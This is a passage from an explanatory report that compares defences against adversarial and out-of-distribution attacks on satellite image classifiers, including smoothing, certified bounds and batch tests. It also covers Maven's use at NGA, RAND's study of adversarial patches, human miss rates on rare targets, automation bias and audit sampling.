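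They also give a theoretical reason to expect some protection. Take two classes, and let z be the true probability of the first. Standard training with unlimited data leads to the prediction z. If an attacker can shift the prediction by β, the best prediction under attack is

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the confidence drops to 0.82 and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47, so an attacker trying to lower the entropy has to reduce it by more. The argument covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches its ideal end point. Higher entropy also doesn't help by itself, because it rises on ordinary images too, and a threshold works only if their entropy stays distinct from that of the images it should detect.

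A direct test mixed 8,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with 800 pictures of new classes from CIFAR-100, and the attack lowered the networks' uncertainty about the new classes. For five of the six networks tested, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For the sixth it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, although 64% of this network's labels were still correct under attack, almost as many as for the others. A defence that protects a network's labels therefore may not protect its uncertainty estimates.

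The researchers point out that the uncertainty did not break down completely, whereas it does in undefended networks. Ranking images by uncertainty was still of little practical use, since the area under the precision-recall curve for unfamiliar images was at most 0.13 under attack, compared with 0.09 for a random order.

Five of the six networks also performed poorly without any attack, separating unaltered handwritten digits from CIFAR-10 photographs with AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.78. An operator who downloads such a network for its resistance to attacks could get a detector that is worse at spotting unaltered but unfamiliar images.

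### Proven limits on confidence

A failed attack can't show that no harmful change exists. Interval bounds can, because they give a number that the confidence doesn't exceed on any image within the allowed change. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Each pixel value xᵢ may lie anywhere between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε.
2. A unit that computes Σ wᵢxᵢ + b can then move by at most ε × Σ |wᵢ| from its original value.
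3. A ReLU keeps the order of numbers, so the program applies it to both ends of the interval.
4. After the last layer, the program has an upper limit on how far each logit can lead each of the others.

Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the largest possible leads of water over the other three classes. Then

p(water) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−u₁) + exp(−u₂) + exp(−u₃)).

If all three limits are 0.5, the probability of water is at most 0.35 on every altered version of the tile. If the same calculation caps every other class below 0.5, the rule in the running case flags the tile whatever the attacker does within ε. The highest confidence an attacker can produce lies between the value found by an attack and the upper limit given by interval bounds.

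The upper estimate can be far too high. If two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation treats them separately and allows a difference of up to 2ε. These overestimates build up over many layers, and for a network with standard training the upper estimate can easily be close to 1. Developers therefore include the upper estimate in the outlier-exposure loss, so that training makes it small on the outliers. This restricts the weights the network can use, so a developer has to check how much it reduces accuracy and ordinary detection.

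Chen and colleagues list *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) among earlier work that dealt mainly with disguised unfamiliar images. A cap on confidence addresses only that threat, so it doesn't stop an attacker from raising the model's uncertainty about images of wheat fields to fill the queue. It also can't help with the solar farm image, which had a confidence of 0.95 before anyone altered it, because the cap can't be lower than the confidence on the original.

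### Averaging over noisy copies

Smoothing works with an existing network. The system adds random noise to several copies of the image and uses their typical score. This can defeat an attack that relies on a small range of images to which the network gives high confidence, because the noise moves most copies outside that range.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, combine the typical score with a measure of its stability. Their system, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies with any existing detector, where a high score means familiar. It takes the median, M, and the median distance of the scores from M, called D. With τ as the value of M that 95% of held-out ordinary images exceed, the final score is

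min(τ, M) + max(0, M − τ) × (1 + 0.05/D).

Suppose τ is 0.5 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If D is 0.01 for the first and 0.1 for the second, their final scores are 2.3 and 0.95. The idea is that scores vary more around unfamiliar images. An image with a median of 0.4, which is below τ, keeps 0.4 as its final score however small its D is.

Under this formula, the final score exceeds τ exactly when the median does, so the stability bonus would make no difference at the strict setting of the invented day or at the middle setting, which flags 5% of ordinary tiles. It matters only at more cautious thresholds. On ImageNet without attacks, the average AUROC was 0.842 with or without the bonus.

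The amount of noise matters more. These AUROCs are for CIFAR-10 with GEN, a score related to entropy, and attacks that make unfamiliar images look familiar:

| Noise | Unaltered | Up to 2 levels | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | – | 0.569 | 0.241 | 0.035 |
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
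| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues recommend a noise level of 0.1 and describe the loss on unaltered images as minimal. An operator might disagree, because the false alarm rate needed to catch 95% of unfamiliar images rises from 32% at the lowest noise level to 46% at 0.1. On the invented day, that is about 1,340 extra false alarms.

ROSS also helped against attacks that make ordinary images look unfamiliar, which could flood an analyst's queue. At four levels, it raised the AUROC from 0.524 to 0.720. The 25 copies run in parallel, so the time per small photograph rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds, but the copies of a large satellite tile might not fit on the processor together.

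All the attacks in the table targeted the original score without accounting for the smoothing. Stoica and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that averaged over noise, using five noisy copies and changes of up to four levels. It lowered AUROC by about three percentage points less than the simple attack did. They argue that at low noise levels the original score gives the attacker a more precise direction. That may be right, but an attacker can use whichever attack works best, and one small test is weak evidence that no stronger attack exists.

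Smoothing can provably limit how far an attack moves the median score, but the limit isn't useful at these noise levels. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and r the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. After any such change, the median score must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original image's noisy scores, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At r = σ these are the 16th and 84th percentiles, which can be useful limits. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by two levels gives r = 0.43. If σ is 0.1, fewer than one noisy copy in 100,000 would score beyond each limit, so 25 copies aren't enough to estimate the limits.

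### Checking whether the label is stable

A related defence makes small, harmless changes to an image and checks whether the label stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested one version, the Decision Consistency Framework. It makes six versions of an image by rotating it two degrees, changing its brightness and contrast by 10%, adding slight noise, blurring it and compressing it as a JPEG. The score is the average of the share of versions that keep the label and one minus the average change in confidence. If three versions keep the label and the average change in confidence is 0.3, the score is (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6.

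On unaltered images the score was a poor substitute for softmax confidence. For 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.920 for confidence, and in other tests it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let the margin be the gap between the top two logits, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits. The label can change only if

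margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖.

The wheat field has a margin of 3.0, so its logits would have to move by at least 2.1 to change its label. On unaltered images, the logits move about as far when the label is right as when it is wrong, so the labels that change are mostly those with small margins. Softmax confidence already ranks these images as uncertain. An attacked image can have a large margin and still change label, because small changes to the image move its logits unusually far.

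The inequality also gives a guarantee that requires no labelled images. The operator measures √2 × ‖Δ‖ on unlabelled images and sets a conformal threshold for the margin, so that an image rarely both passes the threshold and changes its predicted class. At a 5% limit on such cases, the rule certified 23% of images on average and stayed within the limit in all 84 runs. The guarantee covers only the six mild changes and images like those used for calibration, so it does not extend to attacks.

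The consistency score detected PGD attacks that were not designed to evade the check much better than softmax confidence did. For perturbations of up to four levels, its AUROC for separating attacked images from unaltered ones was 0.80, compared with 0.105 for confidence. The researchers then also optimized the attack to keep the new label stable under the six changes. They used the sensitivity workaround for JPEG compression because its rounding would otherwise have hidden the gradient. The table shows, for four networks, how often the attack changed the label and how well the score detected the attacked images.

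| Weight on stability | Success, 4 levels | AUROC, 4 levels | Success, 8 levels | AUROC, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the largest weight, attacked images looked more stable than ordinary ones, but the network mislabelled few of them. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker could rarely fool the network and keep the image stable at the same time.

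The middle row is more worrying for an operator because, at eight levels, 86% of attacks succeeded and the AUROC was 0.67. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 15% of the attacked images. The catch rate may be higher for successful attacks, since wrong labels tended to be less stable than right ones. But an attacker with the model's parameters can try many images and weights, and submit only one that passes. The researchers tested a single form of adaptive attack and don't claim that the framework is robust. They also altered only ordinary images, so they didn't test whether the check would catch a disguised solar farm.

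### Testing images in batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a whole batch of new images with a set of trusted ones. It measures how widely the network's features are spread across the batch and how much each image's features vary with added noise. It then combines these two statistics into a single measure of how much the batch differs from the trusted set.

To decide whether the difference is large, the program pools the two sets, repeatedly splits them at random, and computes the difference for each split. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones. If the batch is ordinary, every split is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. Like the conformal threshold, this limit relies on exchangeability, so a batch of tiles from one scene, compared with trusted tiles from many scenes, could set off the alarm without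 an attack.

USAD flagged every batch of ten when all the images in the batch were changed by up to four levels. An adaptive attack that also tried to reduce the difference lowered the detection rate to 82%, but the rate rose to 99.8% with batches of 20. The feature-spread statistic used alone caught only 19% of batches of ten when an attack targeted it. Larger batches help here because averaging over many images reveals small differences that can't be detected in one.

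The results are weaker for mixed batches. USAD detected 90% of batches of 50 when 20 of the images were attacked and 35% when ten were, and these attacks were not designed to evade it. If only 1% of the tiles are altered, a batch of 50 contains half an altered tile on average, and the alarm would be little better than chance. USAD is therefore better suited to detecting a large influx of altered tiles than a single tile altered to hide a solar farm. It would work best if the operator grouped tiles by supplier or archive, so that tiles from one compromised source filled whole batches.

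An alarm doesn't show which image is responsible. Splitting 10,000 tiles into batches of 50 gives 200 tests, and at a 5% false-alarm limit, about ten batches would raise false alarms. Reviewing those batches would add 500 tiles to the analyst's day. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the test detects any change in the measured properties, so the first snow of winter could set it off.

### Gains and losses compared

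The gains in this table were measured against different attacks, so they can't be ranked against each other. All changes to pixel values are given in levels out of 255.

| Defence | Threat assumed | Adaptive test or proof | Gain | Loss on ordinary and unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | Hidden unfamiliar images and flagged ordinary ones, 1 level | Ten-step attack on confidence | AUROC under attack from 0.25 to 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.03 to 0.61 on CIFAR-100, compared with outlier exposure | Label accuracy down 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100 |
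| Networks trained to protect labels | Hidden unfamiliar images, 8 levels | 150-step attack on entropy | AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 on new classes for five networks, 0.35 for a sixth | AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.78 on unaltered digits for five of six |
| Interval bounds | Hidden unfamiliar images, any change up to ε | Proof | A cap on confidence around each image | Depends on the training; no help if the original image is confident |
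| ROSS | Hidden unfamiliar images and flagged ordinary ones, 4 levels | One small adaptive test | AUROC from 0.24 to 0.72 against an attack that ignores smoothing | AUROC on unaltered images of 0.85, compared with 0.91 at the lowest noise |
| Decision consistency | Relabelled ordinary images, 4 levels | One form of adaptive attack | AUROC of 0.67 when 70% of attacks succeed | Worse than confidence at finding ordinary errors; 8 to 15 times the computing time |
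| USAD | Batches of altered images, 4 levels | Adaptive attack; proof for false alarms | Detects 82% of fully altered batches of ten | Up to 5% of ordinary batches flagged, with no single image identified |

### Larger changes, other changes and more bands

Most of these tests cap the change to each pixel value, usually at one to eight levels, so that a person would still see the same thing in the image. An attacker can ignore this cap because no analyst looks at the tiles that the rule accepts. At eight levels, the smoothed GEN score on CIFAR-10 already performed close to chance.

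Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much an image has changed. When Kalita and Singh rotated landscape photographs by two degrees, the average Euclidean distance at the network's input was 50.9. Moving all 150,528 input values by four levels gives a distance of only 6.1, so a slight rotation that no analyst would object to is far outside the range that a typical pixel-limit test covers. Distance didn't predict the effect on the label either. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images half as far as brightening did, but it changed 22% of the labels, compared with 3% for brightening. A pixel limit also excludes attacks like Yoon and colleagues', which used rotation and colour.

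None of the five studies attacked satellite images. They used everyday photographs, traffic signs, digits and video, nearly all with three colour bands of 256 levels. Sentinel-2 records 13 bands, so a tile of 64 by 64 pixels can have 53,248 values, over four times as many as the tile in the salt-pond example. If the average sensitivity stayed the same, an attacker could raise the margin four times as far with the same change to each value. The network might be less sensitive to each value when there are more of them, and operators would have to measure their own network to find out. Extra bands could also help the defender, because real surfaces reflect light in characteristic combinations across the bands, and an attack that alters each band separately may produce impossible combinations. None of the defences above checks for impossible combinations.

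## Evidence from field use: overhead imagery and human reviewers

Analysts work with automated detections from satellite images every day, but the agencies that run these systems publish almost nothing about how often the systems miss something. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), for example, analyses overhead imagery for the armed forces, policymakers and disaster responders. Its public documents describe what the software does and who receives the results, but they give no thresholds or miss rates.

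### Maven and Luno

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video. According to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), Maven detects, tags and tracks objects and people in images from aircraft, satellites and other sources, and NGA took over its imagery work in December 2022. Detections appear in a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels.

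In the running case, people look at the tiles the classifier is unsure about, whereas Maven's analysts look mainly at what the software has found. If the software misses an object, no box appears and nothing prompts anyone to look, just as nothing prompts a review when the classifier accepts a solar farm as water. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* adds that alerts go to other systems as well as to analysts, so a person may not be the first to act on a detection.

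People cannot look at more than a small fraction of the imagery collected. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. In a 2025 keynote, NGA's director mentioned millions of detections a day and said that the agency uses AI to help sift them (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Reviewing just one million detections for a minute each would take more than 2,000 analysts eight hours. NGA must therefore have some rule for choosing which detections get a careful look, but it has not described that rule publicly.

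Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) reports that Whitworth also worried about threats his analysts might overlook, and that NGA wanted Maven to spot anomalies as well as known objects. Spotting anomalies is close to the problem of detecting unfamiliar images, but the fact that NGA wanted this ability is not evidence that Maven has it.

NGA claims to be improving its models until they match or exceed human performance, but it gives no figures. The Kyiv Independent repeats older figures from Bloomberg, in which soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The models have changed since, so these figures don't describe the current system, but they show that a change of season can halve a detector's accuracy in military use.

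Official inspectors have examined Maven but have not published error rates. The Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (February 2026) aimed to assess how well NGA had integrated and fielded Maven. According to the NGA Office of Inspector General's summary, the evaluation found significant progress in bringing Maven into NGA's work but no formal process for prioritising and standardising its AI capabilities. The full text and its one recommendation are classified, and the Department of War OIG (also called the DoD OIG) offers no redacted version.

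NGA also accredits models, a process that evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). It had accredited two models by May 2025, according to Whitworth, and ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a later campaign that invites companies into a 90-day process. Outsiders still can't tell what share of objects an accredited model misses.

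A memo seen by Reuters ordered oversight of Maven to move from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office within 30 days (Free Malaysia Today, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, 2026). According to CSIS, the order covers Maven Smart System, the software platform where users see the detections.

Luno, NGA's programme for buying commercial analysis, comes closer to land-cover mapping. *NGA taps Vantor for AI change detection from space* (Oxford, 2026) reports a $5.3 million contract for Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, to detect changes in buildings, roads and vegetation for NGA's land-cover classification. An earlier contract, reported in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025), covers aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars, with results due within hours of each image. Defense Daily's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For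 Maritime Domain Awareness* uses the company's own words to describe a $22 million option for Planet Labs to detect events at sea, such as transfers between ships. *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (Vance, 2026) reports that NGA has also called on industry for change detection worldwide.

These reports establish what NGA has bought, but the only evidence of how well it works is the contractors' claims. Vantor, for example, says its models work across sensor types and data providers. No published test supports this, and the uncertainty scores of Kondylatos and colleagues depended strongly on image resolution.

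### Patches on overhead images

An attacker on the ground has to alter the scene itself, for instance with a printed or painted pattern called an adversarial patch. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten asked whether patches that fool a detector are themselves easy to detect. He worked at IQT Labs, part of an organisation that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

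Van Etten took ten patches from two academic papers and pasted them digitally, at random sizes and positions, onto 1,667 images from RarePlanes, a collection of satellite pictures of aircraft. He kept a fifth of these for validation and trained a detector to find the patches. On a separate set of 1,029 images, it reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no missed patches and no false alarms. If each image held one patch, that score corresponds to about two errors.

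The test images contained the same ten patches as the training images, so the result shows that a defender can find known patches. An attacker could design a new patch to evade this detector, much as Carlini and Wagner evaded earlier detectors. Van Etten left such "stealthy" patches to later work. The F1 score also doesn't give the false alarm rate on ordinary tiles. That rate would matter a great deal if only one tile in a million carried a patch.

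### What an attacker has to know and control

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied whether attacks like these would be practical in a military conflict. To examine the role of the attacker's knowledge, they first trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 that labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then ran single-step attacks on it, using either the classifier itself or a stand-in that the attacker had to build.

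| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the model secret made little difference. An attacker who had to guess the design and collect new training data still brought accuracy down to 18%, or to 20% when that data was heavily blurred. But these attacks only had to change the model's label. Making the model confident in the wrong label is harder, and RAND didn't test how well attacks that do this transfer from a substitute model to the real one.

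The attacker's lack of control over the image was a much bigger obstacle. The researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches, and ran three detectors on the video. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the detectors. Patches added digitally cut the detection rate to nearly zero. Printed patches interfered at about 100 feet, where the detectors split the Jeep into two objects, but they stopped working above that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The attacker also cannot control the angle, the distance or the light.

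From this, Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimated that a patch would need to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic distances. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. In simulated radar images, reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining on such images restored it to 56%, and the bright spots the reflectors create would attract an analyst's attention.

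Some of this reassurance doesn't apply to a land-cover map. RAND calculated that even a patch with a 99% success rate would let a video detector recognise a vehicle every 3.3 seconds, but a satellite may take only one picture per pass. The patch is too large for a moving vehicle, but not for a large fixed site such as a solar farm. The experiment also used only one vehicle and one location, and its detectors had no "Jeep" class. It is good evidence that a physical attack is difficult, but only weak evidence of how difficult a better-funded attack would be.

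None of these obstacles affects an attacker who can alter the digital file, because the changed file reaches the classifier without any printing, distance or weather in between. If the attacker also has the model, the white-box results apply in full. RAND's digital patches almost always succeeded, which shows how much an attacker gains from being able to alter the file.

RAND set digital delivery aside because the attacker would need access to the defender's network, where more destructive attacks would also be possible. That argument is weaker when images come from outside suppliers. Under its contract, Vantor combines its own images with those from other companies' satellites, and a person at a supplier could alter files before delivery without entering the customer's network. There is no public evidence that this has happened. An operator can make such tampering harder by checking digital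 signatures that the satellite's owner attaches when the image is first processed, although a signature doesn't help if the image was altered before it was signed.

### Rare targets and tired eyes

An analyst may still miss an unfamiliar or adversarial image sent for review, because people overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among jumbled objects, in a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when one in two pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

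Later studies reached different conclusions about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the effect mostly disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many had pressed "nothing there" out of habit. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* that a correction button wasn't enough in harder searches such as baggage X-rays. The button is still worth having because it adds very little work.

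Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to a hospital's normal screening work. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those mammograms, but only 12% when they saw the same cases in a session where half the cases had cancer.

For the satellite operator, the threshold therefore affects the analyst's performance as well as the workload. On the invented day, unfamiliar tiles make up 23% of the queue at the strict setting, 11% at the middle one and 4% at the cautious one. The rule flags 30, 60 and 90 of the day's 100 unfamiliar tiles at these settings, but if the volunteers' miss rates carried over, the analyst would recognise only about 27, 51 and 71. Moving from middle to cautious would then take about 75 reviews per extra catch, compared with 50 if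 the analyst recognised every flagged unfamiliar tile. These estimates are rough because the volunteers knew what they were looking for. A satellite analyst has to notice that a tile belongs to no known class, which may be harder.

### Agreeing with the machine

The analyst may also give too much weight to the software's answer, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

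Long experience therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. Reading mammograms differs from reviewing satellite tiles, and the analyst in the running case at least knows that the classifier was unsure. But the analyst still sees a suggested label in a yellow box and may have little time to question it. Whitworth described Army leaders who want units to make a thousand targeting decisions in an hour. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20, the size he gave for one that used Maven, would have 72 seconds per decision if each decided alone.

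A simple precaution is to hide the classifier's label until the analyst has entered their own. The analyst's list of labels also needs a "none of these" option, which the classifier lacks.

### From 90% to 63%

Suppose the threshold flags 90% of unfamiliar images and the analyst recognises 70% of those. The whole chain catches

0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63,

or 63%. Of 100 unfamiliar tiles, 10 never reach the analyst and 27 reach the analyst but go onto the map with a wrong label. Most of the losses are then in the review room, and so is most of the room for improvement. Raising the analyst's rate from 70% to 80% would add nine catches. Raising the threshold's rate from 90% to 95% would add three or four, and it would lengthen the queue considerably. Even a threshold that flagged every unfamiliar tile would bring the total only to 70.

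A weak reviewer also changes which threshold is best. When a miss counted as much as 20 reviews, the middle setting had a clearly lower total than the strict one. If the analyst recognises only 70% of the unfamiliar tiles, that advantage disappears, with the middle setting totalling the equivalent of 1,715 reviews and the strict one 1,709.

An analyst can correct the map without noticing anything odd about an invisibly altered image. An analyst who sees the altered wheat field will label it farmland, although nobody will learn that an attack took place. This works only if the threshold flags the tile for the analyst. If an attack on unfamiliar tiles cut the share flagged from 90% to 10%, the chain would catch 7% of them, and a flawless analyst could raise this only to 10%.

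### Random audits

The operator should have people check a random sample of accepted images, because only this directly measures what the rule misses in real use. Planting unfamiliar images in the stream measures misses only for the kinds of images planted.

If a share s of accepted images are misses, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. This reaches 95% when n is about 3/s. Finding one miss shows only that misses exist. To estimate their rate to within about 20% (one standard error), the auditors need to find around 25 misses.

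| Setting | Misses among accepted images | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks to find 25 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 141 | 421 | 3,500 |
| Middle | 1 in 236 | 706 | 5,900 |
| Cautious | 1 in 793 | 2,374 | 19,800 |

At 200 checks a day, the middle setting takes four days to reach the first goal and a month to reach the second. The cautious setting takes over three months, by which time the season has changed. If 1,000 checks find no misses, the operator can be 95% confident that misses make up less than 0.3% of accepted images. At the middle setting, that could still mean as many as 28 misses a day.

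These numbers assume that auditors catch every target, but volunteers missed 30% of targets when one in a hundred items was a target, and the targets in an audit are even rarer. If auditors recognise 70% of the misses, the audit needs about 1,000 checks instead of 706. Planting known examples in the audit helps because it shows how many the auditors overlook and makes targets less rare.

The sample should be drawn from all accepted images, including those with the lowest uncertainty. Checking only images just below the threshold would save time, but it would miss the solar farm with an uncertainty of 0.05. An operator can sample doubtful regions or suppliers more heavily and correct for this in the estimate, provided every accepted image has some chance of being selected.

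Audits are much better at finding a broad failure than a single attack. If a new sensor causes hundreds of misses a day, 200 checks will probably reveal it within a day. If an attacker has altered one tile among 9,445 accepted ones, the same 200 checks have a 2% chance of including it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect the time needed to discover an attack to vary widely, depending on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts. Developing a countermeasure would then take days to weeks.
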